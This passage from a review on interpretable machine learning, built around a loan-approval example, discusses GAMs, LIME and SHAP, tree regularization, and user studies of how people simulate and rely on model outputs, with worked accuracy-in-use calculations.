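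Plots may even discourage people from investigating further. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 119 machine learning practitioners. Those given static GAM or SHAP plots spent a fifth as much time on the task as a control group given neither, and their answers about the data and model were 17% less accurate. The researchers suggest that people settled for an explanation that seemed good enough. The control group could still write code to produce its own explanations. The 17% figure combines both kinds of plot, so it doesn't show the effect of GAM plots alone.

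Experience has an uncertain effect. In the 2020 survey, people who had worked with machine learning for longer read the plots more accurately, but Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) found in *From Curiosity to Caution* that novices did slightly better than experts among 23 SHAP users. None of these studies recruited doctors or loan officers, who would know more about the cases and probably less about the plots.

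### Fitting a GAM to its reader

Several GAMs can predict equally well but have quite different curves, so a lender could choose the one that suits its staff. Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, tested this with 108 people who had management experience. They prepared 92 GAMs that predicted bike rentals with similar accuracy. The models differed in which features they left out, how many interactions they included, how detailed their curves were, and whether the curves for temperature and wind speed could change direction.

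In the personalized group, 53 people rated a series of models for helpfulness, and an algorithm used the ratings to choose a final model for each person. The 55 people in the control group received a final model at random. Everyone then wrote five business insights based on their final model. The insights scored an average of 1.82 out of 6 in the personalized group and 1.88 in the control group, which is not a significant difference. The groups also did not differ significantly in how useful or easy to use they found their models.

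The algorithm chose 44 different models for the 53 people. Rosenberger and colleagues take this as evidence that readers have different needs, but the number alone is weak evidence, because picking a model at random for each person would produce about 40 different ones. The ratings of particular settings are more informative. Nearly everyone disliked the models that prevented only the wind speed curve from changing direction, but opinions were divided on the models that prevented this for both wind speed and temperature.

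A curve that never changes direction has no kinks, so Kruschel and colleagues' formula gives it the lowest possible effort. The low ratings for the wind speed setting suggest that readers don't always find the easiest curves the most helpful. Neither study shows which curves lead to the fewest wrong decisions. To find out, a lender would have to give staff several equally accurate GAMs and count their mistakes on the same applicants.

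## Neural networks seen through explanations

Readers of a GAM's curves see the model itself, while users of a large neural network usually see only an explanation of it. These users' predictions about the network can be wrong because the explanation is inaccurate or because they misread it.

Suppose an explanation matches the lender's network for 90 of 100 applicants, and staff read it correctly 80% of the time whether it matches or not. They get the network's output right for 72 applicants by reading a correct explanation correctly, and for two more by misreading a wrong one. Of their 26 mistakes, 18 come from misreading a correct explanation and eight from reading a wrong one correctly. A longer explanation might match the network for 97 applicants, so a researcher who measured only fidelity would choose it. But if staff read it correctly only 70% of the time, they would get the network's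 output right for about 69 applicants instead of 74.

### What LIME and SHAP tell a reader

Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, explain one output at a time by giving each feature a number. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the case, records the network's output for each, and fits a linear equation to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. SHAP starts from the network's average output and fills in the case's features one by one. A feature's number is the change in output when it is filled in, averaged over every possible order.

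For example, the loan network gives four equally common kinds of applicant, all earning $40,000, an average score of 2.04. The applicant who owes $15,000 and has been in the job for three years scores −0.14. Filling in the debt first lowers the average from 2.04 to 0.78, and filling in the years then lowers it to −0.14. In the other order, the years lower it to 1.58 and the debt then lowers it to −0.14. Averaging the two orders gives −1.49 for the debt and −0.69 for the years.

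| Debt | Years in job | Network's score | SHAP: debt | SHAP: years | Score rebuilt from averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7,000 | 10 | 3.30 | +1.03 | +0.23 | 3.76 |
| $7,000 | 3 | 3.30 | +1.49 | −0.23 | 2.84 |
| $15,000 | 10 | 1.70 | −1.03 | +0.69 | 1.24 |
| $15,000 | 3 | −0.14 | −1.49 | −0.69 | 0.32 |

A clerk who studies these explanations might try to learn what a debt of $15,000 does in general. It contributes −1.03 for one applicant and −1.49 for another, an average of −1.26. Three years in the job contributes −0.46 on average. Adding both averages to 2.04 gives 0.32, which means "approve", but the network refuses this applicant. The clerk's prediction is wrong because the effect of debt in this network depends on job tenure, and one average per feature can't express that. The error occurs even though each SHAP explanation adds up exactly to the network's score and the clerk's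 arithmetic is correct.

### Rebuilding predictions from explanations

Selbæk and Hammer used the clerk's procedure as a test in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (September 2026). They reasoned that a correct account of how a model works should let someone reconstruct its outputs.

For SHAP and LIME, they collect each feature's contributions across many training cases and sort them by the feature's value into 20 groups of about equal size. They average each group and join the averages into a curve. To predict a new case, they read the height of each curve at that case's feature value and add the heights. They fit only a constant that sets the overall level, so a good score can't come from another model filling gaps in the explanation. They also tested two methods that produce curves directly. One, partial dependence, sets a feature to a given value in every case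 and averages the model's outputs.

Selbæk and Hammer used 13 real datasets, on subjects such as wine quality, diabetes and spam, and nine artificial ones. On each, they trained a neural network and three other opaque models: a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a support vector machine. They compared the predictions rebuilt from the explanations with the model's own on cases that neither the model nor the explanation had used. On the real data, the SHAP curves reproduced about 80% of the variance in the models' outputs, partial dependence 70% and LIME 54%.

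They also used the AUC to compare the rebuilt predictions with the truth. The AUC is the chance that a predictor scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Opaque models, average of the four types | 0.917 |
| GAM fitted directly to the data | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
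| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer take these numbers as evidence against Rudin's position, because a lender who keeps the opaque model gets its higher accuracy along with explanations that convey almost as much about the outcome as a GAM would. This is a fair argument when software displays the model's output, but it doesn't help someone who has to work out the output from the explanation, because the SHAP curves are slightly less accurate than a GAM that needs no explanation. The extra accuracy of the opaque models comes from interactions between features, which a sum of curves leaves out. The 0.917 is also an average over four types of model, only one of which is a neural network.

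Partial dependence curves can describe neural networks poorly when features are strongly correlated. On artificial data with a correlation of 0.85 between features, the curves reproduced about 90% of the variance in the two tree-based models' outputs but only 54% for the network. Selbæk and Hammer suggest, but did not test, that this happens because the method feeds the models combinations of values that almost never occur together. A tree-based model can only return values it learned from real cases, while a network extrapolates and may return something extreme. They estimate that the loss from leaving the curves unadjusted is 1–2% at correlations more typical of real data.

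The test measures how much information an explanation provides, but a person may extract much less. The spam data have 57 features, so a prediction for a single email takes 57 readings and a long sum. The program does this without error, but a person's small misreadings would add up, as they do with a GAM. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that an explanation spread over forty features could score well and still be useless to a practitioner.

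Scoring explanations by how simple they look is unreliable. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations, by adding noise to the curves or shuffling their values, and checked whether six measures rated the intact version better. Their own measure did 97% of the time. Two standard measures, which give better scores to explanations that concentrate on a few features, did only about a third of the time. Noise tends to exaggerate individual features, so a damaged explanation can look simpler than a correct one.

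### Checking LIME and SHAP against a known answer

An explanation of a GAM can be checked against the true importance of each feature, which anyone can calculate from the model's curves, whereas nobody has the true importances for a neural network. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained a GAM to identify people who had had a heart attack, using a US health survey with 442,067 respondents. They then applied LIME and SHAP to the GAM as if it were a black box.

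They used Kendall's τ to compare the feature rankings. It is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. SHAP reached 0.724 when it used 25 sampled cases and 0.870 with 500. LIME stayed at about 0.63 however many cases it used. If there are no ties, these values mean that LIME put about 81% of feature pairs in the right order, compared with about 94% for SHAP with 500 cases. Only about six of LIME's ten most important features were in the GAM's true top ten.

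A doctor who read LIME's list perfectly would therefore get about four of the ten strongest features wrong. Selbæk and Hammer found that LIME did much better once they rescaled its curves, because the method shrinks its estimates. But shrinking every feature by the same proportion wouldn't change their order, so it can't explain the wrong rankings on the health survey.

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in how the methods define a feature's importance. The GAM lists the effect of an interaction separately, while SHAP divides it between the features involved. The comparison also concerns importance across the whole survey, so it doesn't show how often LIME or SHAP would mislead a doctor about one patient.

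### People reading contributions

*CoAX*, the experiment in which people added up contributions while they could see them, also measured how well they predicted the model's output. Rawshan and colleagues used three datasets, each with five features. They used a neural network explained with LIME for the wine data, and boosted trees for the other two datasets. Some participants saw signed contributions, with bars pointing towards one output or the other. Others saw only importance, which gave the size of each contribution that supported the output and showed opposing ones as zero. A third group saw no explanations.

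Everyone practised on ten cases with feedback. They then predicted 18 cases with their explanation in view and 18 without it, and later repeated the whole procedure.

| Share of outputs predicted correctly | Wine (network) | Income (boosted trees) | Forest type (boosted trees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed contributions in view | 83.8% | 85.8% | 94.7% |
| Importance in view | 65.4% | 80.1% | 61.7% |
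| Signed contributions hidden | 66.7% | 79.7% | 56.6% |
| Importance hidden | 69.1% | 73.7% | 58.6% |
| Never saw an explanation | 61.3% | 68.4% | 58.0% |

Signed contributions helped a great deal while people could see them, but mainly because they nearly reveal the output. On the forest data, people were right 94.7% of the time when they could see the bars showing these contributions. Without the bars, they did no better than people who had never seen an explanation, so they had learned little about the model itself. For the network, hiding the bars lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 66.7%, which was not significantly better than the 61.3% of the group without explanations.

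The explanations for the forest data came from SHAP. Its contributions add up exactly to the model's score, while LIME's only approximate it. This may be why people did best on the forest data, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

Removing the direction of each contribution lowered people's accuracy by 18 percentage points on the network and 33 on the forest data. Bars that give only importance don't show whether a high alcohol content makes a wine "Type 1" or "Type 2", so people had to work that out from feedback. Some tried to infer the type from the importance bars alone. One student in a 20-person preliminary study concluded that a wine was Type 1 whenever its vinegar taint was more important than its alcohol. This is wrong because a feature can be equally important for either output. In the main experiment, only 3–7% of sessions fitted that approach. In another 22–35%, people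 seem to have ignored the importance bars and used only the wine's or person's features.

### Heatmaps and image patches

Older experiments with image networks had already shown that explanations can make people worse at predicting a network's output. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) showed online workers photographs that a network had misclassified, together with the correct label. The workers had to pick the network's wrong label from five options. Some also saw explanations in the form of heatmaps from three methods.

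The heatmaps lowered accuracy from 81% to 73% in the first experiment and from 73% to 63% in the second, where two separate groups of workers saw the same images. Accuracy fell most where the network had confused two similar-looking things (from 84% to 66%) or had apparently inferred the label from the background (from 59% to 41%), as when it labelled a bathroom "shower curtain". Where the network seemed to have used only part of an object, accuracy was slightly higher with heatmaps, but not significantly.

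The experiment's design explains some of this. Four of the five options were labels drawn at random from a thousand, so workers could often find the right one by picking the label that best matched the photograph. Heatmaps may have distracted them from this shortcut. The experiment also included only the network's mistakes, so it did not test how well workers could predict the network when it is right.

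*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of explanation with nearly 1,000 people and hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. They found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In the other task, they saw four possible predictions for the same image, each with an explanation, and had to choose the correct one. They chose correctly about 40% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

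One of the four methods, ProtoTree, is a neural network built around a decision tree. Each question in the tree is whether the image contains something similar to a stored patch, such as part of a bird's wing. The tree that Kim and colleagues used had 511 questions and paths of up to ten steps, which overwhelmed people in pilot studies. In the actual experiment, participants answered only the last two questions on a path that was otherwise already completed. They still had to judge similarity as the network does, and Kim and colleagues found that people's judgments differed from the network's. Giving a network the form of a tree therefore doesn't make it as easy to follow as a tree on tabular data, because whether a patch looks like a certain wing has no single right answer, as a yes/no question about debt does.

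Participants still preferred a model with explanations. They said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate.

### Training a network to suit a small tree

Instead of finding a better explanation for an existing network, developers can train the network so that a simple explanation fits it. Mike Wu, Finale Doshi-Velez and others proposed a method for this, tree regularization, in 2017. Ordinary training minimises a network's prediction error. Tree regularization minimises

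prediction error + λ × average path length

The developer finds the path length by fitting a decision tree to the network's outputs and counting the average number of questions the tree needs per case. The setting λ determines how much accuracy the developer will give up for a shorter path. With λ at zero, the network trains as usual, while a large λ favours networks that a small tree can imitate.

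Training makes small changes to the weights that lower the total, but a tree's path length changes in jumps, so a small change to the weights usually doesn't affect it. The method therefore trains a second, small network to estimate the path length from the first network's weights. This estimate changes smoothly, so it can be used to work out which way to adjust the weights.

The result is still a network, and the tree still disagrees with it in some cases. Suppose the network is right about 920 of 1,000 loan applicants, the tree is right about 850, and the two disagree about 100. The decision is yes or no, so exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. The network must be right about 85 of those 100 applicants and the tree about 15, because only that split gives the network its lead of 70. The network's entire advantage therefore comes from cases where the tree predicts its decision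 incorrectly.

Staff who read this tree perfectly and act on it will be right for 850 applicants, the same number as if the lender had no network. If the software also shows the network's output, staff will sometimes see "refuse" beside a path that ends in "approve", with no explanation for the difference. The lender could send the 100 applicants on whom the tree and the network disagree to a manager, who would know that the network is usually right about them but wouldn't know why.

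Stronger regularization can reduce the number of disagreements between the network and the tree, but it also limits how much the network can improve on the tree. If they disagree about only 30 applicants, the network can be right about at most 30 more than the tree. The lender might as well use the tree then, unless those few decisions are worth a great deal.

### Complex algorithms that people can predict

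The experiment with 25 ways of ranking social media posts is the best evidence that simple models aren't always predictable. Popowski and colleagues argue that three conditions matter more than complexity: availability (the idea behind the algorithm comes to mind easily), compactness (it is a single idea) and alignment (the algorithm applies the idea as people would).

Each participant studied at least 12 political posts in ranked order and answered ten practice questions with feedback before the 30 test questions. Participants predicted the five algorithms that met all three conditions with an average accuracy of 85%, and the other 20 with an average of 54%. Accuracy on the least predictable of the five (79.6%) was higher than on the most predictable of the other 20 (61.6%).

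The published regression also gives an estimate for every combination of conditions. The percentages below are its coefficients converted into the accuracy of a typical participant, which is why the first is higher than the plain average of 85%.

| Available | Compact | Aligned | Example of a ranking | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | how factual a post sounds, rated by a language model | 89% |
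| yes | yes | no | number of likes, with some posts swapped at random | 58% |
| no | yes | yes | number of first-person pronouns | 58% |
| no | no | yes | a mixture of pronouns, word length and punctuation | 58% |
| yes | no | yes | writing quality, with the order reversed for some posts depending on their likes | 53% |
| no | yes | no | first-person pronouns, with random swaps | 53% |
| yes | no | no | a mixture of four conservative values, rated by a weaker language model | 49% |
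| no | no | no | the grammatical mixture, with random swaps | 48% |

Meeting two conditions was hardly better than meeting none. An operation count like the one Slack and colleagues proposed would put the pronoun ranking and the language model's ranking in the wrong order.

However, the pronoun ranking isn't necessarily hard to apply just because it was hard to discover. Among people in the three-condition groups, 61% described the algorithm correctly or nearly so, compared with less than 1% of the others. People whose description matched completely were right 97.5% of the time, whichever algorithm they had. If Popowski and colleagues had told participants to count the pronouns, most would probably have done very well. People can read the rule in a printed decision tree, so the experiment is a stronger argument against judging networks by their complexity than against trees.

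The study also doesn't establish that all three conditions are necessary. The researchers themselves decided which algorithms met each condition, and random swaps limit how well anyone could predict. In an earlier version of the study, people predicted a ranking by likes divided by views significantly better than chance, although that algorithm wasn't supposed to be compact. A follow-up showed that they had used other features that happened to correlate with the ratio, and the final study left the algorithm out. The test pairs were also easy in one respect, because one post always came from the top eighth of the ranking and the other from the bottom eighth. Loan applicants near the boundary between approval and refusal would be harder to tell apart.

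People could also predict the algorithm correctly while misunderstanding how it worked. Many people who saw posts ranked by likes thought that replies, reposts or views counted as well. They still predicted accurately, because ranking the posts they saw by any of the four gave the same order. They would have been wrong about a post with many views and few likes. Similarly, a loan officer who thinks a network relies on income when it uses debt will predict its decisions well until an applicant has both a high income and a large debt.

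When people can predict a network because they share its concept, their predictions fail mostly where the network departs from that concept, which includes the cases it gets wrong. A loan officer who expects the network to approve everyone who will repay cannot tell which good borrowers it will refuse. Popowski and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and note that anticipating an algorithm's errors often requires knowing how it works internally, which their participants did not.

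## Acting on a model's output

In most workplaces, software calculates and displays the model's output, so a loan officer only has to decide whether to follow or override it, without tracing a path through a tree or adding up readings from curves. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure this behaviour, distinguishes overreliance from under-reliance, which means rejecting an output that is right. A model that staff can read might reduce both mistakes, but it might also lead them to follow its output more often, whether it is right or wrong.

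### Accuracy when people can override the model

Let a be model accuracy, r₁ the chance that a person follows a right output, and r₂ the chance that they follow a wrong one. In a yes/no decision, the person is right after following a right output (a × r₁ of cases) or overriding a wrong one ((1 − a) × (1 − r₂) of cases). Accuracy in use is therefore

H = a·r₁ + (1 − a)(1 − r₂)

The earlier formula, for people who work out the output themselves, is the special case in which r₁ and r₂ both equal s.

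Suppose a lender can choose between an interpretable model that its staff can understand and an opaque one that is slightly more accurate. The values below are invented.

| | Clear model | Opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy (a) | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Chance of following a right output (r₁) | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Chance of following a wrong output (r₂) | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Right outputs followed, share of all cases | 0.827 | 0.810 |
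| Wrong outputs overridden, share of all cases | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Accuracy in use (H) | 0.87 | 0.83 |

The clear model is three points less accurate, but staff make better decisions with it, mainly because they reject fewer of its right outputs.

The opaque model comes out ahead if seeing the clear model's workings makes staff accept too many of its wrong outputs. If staff follow 95% of the clear model's right outputs (r₁ = 0.95), they would have to accept more than 97% of its wrong ones (r₂ > 0.97) for this to happen, because only 13% of its outputs are wrong. The clear model would lose its lead much more easily if clarity raised r₁ by less. With r₁ at 0.92, its accuracy in use would be 0.839 if r₂ were 0.70, but 0.826 if r₂ were 0.80, just below the opaque model's 0.830.

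In the table, staff using either model are no more accurate than that model alone. Overriding a model improves accuracy only if people correct more errors than they introduce. Per 100 applicants, staff correct about four of the clear model's errors and introduce just over four of their own. With the opaque model, they correct two and introduce nine. A lender that cared only about accuracy would let the opaque model decide by itself and be right 90% of the time.

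Real users also tend to introduce more errors than they correct. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that draws on several kinds of data, participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. The published shares imply that the AI was right 75% of the time with both the first and the last of the four interfaces. With the first, people followed 68% of the right advice and 56% of the wrong advice, for an accuracy in use of 0.62. With the last, a richer interface, they followed 77% of the right advice and 64% of the wrong advice, and accuracy rose to 0.67. Accuracy rose because people were more willing to follow the advice in general, and most of it was right.

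For this reason, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends reporting people's responses to right and wrong outputs separately. In one of its studies, showing people the AI's prediction improved their accuracy, and adding an explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

Published rates of overreliance often can't be used directly in the formula. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), for instance, reports how often people switched to the AI's decision, counting only cases in which their own first decision differed from it. Suppose an officer working alone is right 70% of the time, whether or not the model is right. When they disagree, the officer switches to a right output 60% of the time and to a wrong one 50% of the time. If the officer always keeps a first decision that matches the output, r₁ is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.88, and r₂ is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5,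 or 0.65. Using the switching rates instead would greatly understate how often the officer accepts right outputs, at 0.6 rather than 0.88.

### Apartment prices with the weights shown or hidden

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether seeing a model's workings changes how people act on it. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression. Some participants had a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the square footage, and others had one that used all eight features on the screen. Half of each group saw the model's weights, and the rest saw the model as a black box. The two-feature model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000.

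The researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both models gave the same prediction when rounded to the nearest $100,000. Because the model's accuracy was practically the same for everyone, differences in behaviour had to come from how the model looked.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people each estimated the prices of 12 apartments. A group of 252 people had no model. The others guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. The last two apartments had unusual layouts, and the model overpriced them. One had one bedroom and two bathrooms and had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model valued it at $1.19 million. The researchers invented the other, a 726-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model valued at about $1.5 million.

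People who saw the two-feature model's weights were the best at guessing their model's predictions, while those who saw all eight weights of the larger model were the worst, with an average error about $129,000 larger. This advantage hardly affected people's own final price estimates. On the ordinary apartments, people followed the clear two-feature model no more closely than the opaque eight-feature one, and the four groups' average errors differed by at most $16,000, on prices that averaged $1.2 million. All four groups did better than people without a model and worse than the model itself.

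For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated prediction. Those with the clear two-feature model estimated $1.48 million on average, so they hardly corrected it. For the two-bathroom apartment, people who saw the weights made larger errors about the price, but they did not stay significantly closer to the model's prediction. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices divided by ten, had similar results.

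In terms of the formula, showing the weights seems to have raised r₂ without raising r₁, the opposite of what a lender would hope for. The experiments don't give values for either rate because the outputs were prices. The practical importance of the effect also depends on how often cases as odd as a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms occur.

### Information overload

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two reasons why people with a clear model missed its mistakes. The first was anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people's guesses of the model's prediction were still on the screen when they gave their own estimates. People with the clear two-feature model guessed its inflated price well. People with a black box wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed lower, closer to a sensible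 price. The second was information overload. The numbers describing the model may have distracted people from the apartment, so that they overlooked the extra bathrooms.

In the third experiment, about 1,000 people estimated all 12 prices before seeing any model, then revised their estimates. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

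A value of 1 means a person adopted the model's prediction, and 0.5 means they moved halfway to it from their own first estimate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no significant difference in this value between the clear two-feature model and the opaque eight-feature one. Seeing the weights no longer made people worse at correcting the predictions for the two overpriced apartments. Both explanations could account for this, because people had already looked closely at each apartment and had their own first estimate as an anchor.

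The fourth experiment removed the guessing step. All 800 participants used the two-feature model, and half saw a red warning whenever an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, as before, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated predictions than people with the black box. With the warning, the two groups did not differ significantly, and both corrected the model more.

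Anchoring on a guess can't be the whole explanation, since there was no guess to anchor on. Overload fits these results, and it would also explain why people who saw eight weights did worst at guessing the model's predictions. But the warning also asked people to take the unusual layout into account, which could have lowered their estimates even if overload wasn't the problem. The two-feature display added only two weights and a constant, which doesn't seem like enough to overload anyone. People may instead have accepted the price because they could see how the model calculated it. The researchers did not record where people looked or how they reasoned, so these explanations are hard to separate.

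Their advice to designers, which works with either explanation, is to flag unusual cases, ask for the person's own judgement first, and hide the model's workings until someone asks for them. A loan officer would then judge an applicant before seeing the tree or the curves.

The experiments compared ways of presenting a model, not types of model. The black box was a linear regression with its weights hidden, and the participants were members of the public. The results are good evidence that showing people a model's workings doesn't reliably help them catch its errors, but they can't show how a real neural network's mistakes would compare with those of a decision tree.

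### A GAM with its curves shown or hidden

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, ran a similar comparison with a GAM. They asked 280 people to make 20 predictions of hourly bike rentals and offered a bonus for accuracy. The GAM used six features, such as temperature and time of day. Its predictions were off by about 80 bikes on average, and the researchers told all participants this. Only half of the participants saw the GAM's shape curves.

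The researchers also varied how much control people had. One group had to decide at the start whether to use all the GAM's predictions unchanged or none of them. A second group made the same choice but could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bikes. The third group always saw the predictions and could change them freely.

| Average error (bikes) | Curves shown | Curves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Accept unchanged or do without | 121.6 | 137.0 |
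| Adjust by up to 50, or do without | 105.8 | 113.4 |
| Change freely | 96.6 | 102.7 |
| Everyone | 108.75 | 115.90 |

The overall difference of about seven bikes was not statistically significant (p = 0.110 in a one-sided test, and 0.09 in an analysis that also accounted for participants' level of control). The published standard deviations give a 95% interval from about four bikes worse with the curves to about 19 better. The overall averages may understate the benefit, because more of the people who saw the curves were in the group with the least control, where errors were largest. Weighting the three groups equally gives a difference of nearly ten bikes. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting an effect of the size they observed would take about 1,300 to 2,000 people, depending on the test.

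The curves also had little effect on whether people chose to use the GAM, which 63.9% did with the curves and 60.2% did without them. Letting people adjust the predictions had a much larger effect, raising the share from 51.1% to 73.9%. Greater use of the GAM improved accuracy because most people were worse at the task than the GAM. Even the group that could change the predictions freely had an average error of 100, compared with about 80 for the GAM on its own.

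This result doesn't show that curves are useless to a lender's staff. Participants saw the curves during the introduction, before they knew they would have to choose whether to use the model, and the researchers didn't check whether anyone studied them. People who declined the model never saw its predictions, so the errors partly reflect that choice. Still, 67 people who had access to the predictions did better than the GAM.

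### Understanding measured directly in two policy studies

Many developers assume that more accurate models are harder to understand. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested this assumption in two studies. In one, 168 US school employees used models that predict whether a student will fail. In the other, 168 people from the real estate industry used models that predict whether a house will sell for at least $645,000.

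Each participant used one interpretable model, either a tree or a linear regression, and one opaque model, a random forest shown with or without SHAP explanations. For each model, participants predicted the output for one student or house, named the most important feature, and rated how well they understood the model and how confusing they found it.

On both tasks and in both studies, people did about as well with the opaque models as with the interpretable ones, and the differences were not statistically significant. They rated the interpretable models as more confusing. With the school data, 78% of people using the tree named first-year grades as the most important feature, compared with 94% for the linear regression, 87% for the forest without SHAP and 96% for the forest with it. With the housing data, people using the tree were split between three features. As in Xuan and colleagues'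 experiment, many chose the feature at the top of the tree.

The trade-off in accuracy was small too. The best opaque model was right 89% of the time in both studies and the best interpretable one 88%. The gap was larger when the researchers considered only the 25% of houses with the highest scores, because an assessor has time to inspect only that many. The best opaque model was right on about 85% of these houses and the best interpretable model on about 78%. But participants never used that opaque model. The forest they used scored 78%, the same as the tree.

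These results weaken the assumption that an opaque model must be harder to predict, but they don't establish that the models are equally easy to predict. Each person predicted only one output per model, so the studies could have missed a moderate difference. Everyone also saw how important each feature was to the model overall, even when its workings were hidden. A teacher who knows that grades matter most can guess that the model will predict failure for a student with poor grades. Shared concepts like this made some of Popowski and colleagues' algorithms predictable. Bell and colleagues did not ask people to decide whether to follow an output, so their results can't be used to estimate r₁ or r₂.

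### The best decision an explanation could support

When an explanation doesn't improve people's decisions, it may have been poor, or there may have been little left to improve. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, separate these possibilities by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker, who knows how every piece of information relates to the outcome and always chooses the best action. The score can be the share of right decisions, or it can weight mistakes differently. For example, a lender could count an unpaid loan as worse than a lost customer, whereas accuracy in use counts both equally.

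Suppose 70% of applicants repay. Someone who approved everyone without looking would be right 70% of the time. Suppose also that an ideal decision-maker with the full files would be right 92% of the time, and that staff who see the network's output reach 83% without an explanation and 85% with one. The measure has three parts:

- **Theoretic value:** the most that anyone could gain from the files over deciding blindly, here 0.92 − 0.70 = 0.22.
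- **Human-complementary value:** the part of this gain that staff don't already achieve, here 0.92 − 0.83 = 0.09. This assumes that nobody could do better by reinterpreting the staff's own decisions.
- **Behavioural value:** what the explanation actually adds, here 0.85 − 0.83 = 0.02.

Staff therefore gain less than a quarter of what was still available. The ideal decision-maker would gain nothing from the explanation, because software calculates it from the features and output they can already see. An explanation can help only people who haven't fully used that information.

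Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments with this measure. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Their accuracy rose by 10 percentage points with heatmaps over the words, by 8 with similar example reviews, and by 7 with heatmaps that highlighted words at random, so much of the gain can't have come from what the heatmaps revealed about the model. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Most of those explanations added almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, so researchers could have predicted the disappointing result from a pilot without explanations.

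They also tested explanations of a neural network's internal features. The task was to judge whether the network had trained on toxic comments. Three features were enough for the ideal decision-maker to gain nearly all the available value, but users simulated by a language model gained only 2 percentage points with three features and 4 with five. Real people might do better or worse.

Part of the shortfall comes from following a model in the wrong cases. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. They are always right if they override only its wrong outputs, but right a third of the time if they override only its correct ones. People can therefore follow a model at a rate that looks ideal and still make poor decisions.

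Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, distinguish two losses. Reliance loss comes from following a model too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. To measure them, they imagine an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the model as often as real people do but can choose the best cases in which to do so. Reliance loss is how much worse this decision-maker does than an unrestricted ideal one, and discrimination loss is how much worse real people do than this decision-maker.

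They applied this to an experiment with questions from the US law school admission test. The researchers who ran the experiment had suspected that explanations caused overreliance. People followed the AI somewhat too often, but this accounted for little of their loss in performance. Most of the loss came from failing to tell when the AI was more likely to be right than they were. The size of that loss is uncertain, because the main analysis lets the ideal decision-maker learn from the same answers used to score it, which overstates how well anyone could do. A second analysis that limits this advantage supported the same conclusions.

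Telling a lender's staff to trust the model more, or to trust it less, would therefore leave most of the problem unsolved. Guo, Wu and colleagues suggest that explanations should help people recognise where a model tends to be right and where it tends to fail. A description of how the model reached one output, such as a LIME or SHAP chart, doesn't do this.

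## When a simpler model does better

For staff who work out a yes/no output themselves, the accuracy-in-use formula turns the choice between a tree and a network into a break-even condition. If a₁ and s₁ are the simpler model's accuracy and simulation accuracy, and a₂ and s₂ are the network's, the simpler model leads to more right decisions when

(2a₁ − 1)(2s₁ − 1) > (2a₂ − 1)(2s₂ − 1)

### The break-even accuracy

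In the worksheet experiment by Slack and colleagues, people simulated trees with an accuracy of 0.771 and networks with an accuracy of 0.598. Doubling these and subtracting 1 gives 0.542 and 0.196. For a tree with accuracy a₁ to beat a network that is never wrong, 2a₁ − 1 must exceed 0.196/0.542, or about 0.36. So once human error is counted, a tree that is right more than about 68% of the time beats even a perfect network. If separate groups of people simulated the trees and the networks, sampling error would put this threshold anywhere from about 62% to 74%.

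The tree's advantage comes mostly from how poorly untrained people did with the network. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that training raises simulation accuracy to 0.95 for the tree and 0.90 for the network.

| Network's model accuracy | Accuracy the tree needs, worksheet figures | Accuracy the tree needs, trained staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
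| 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

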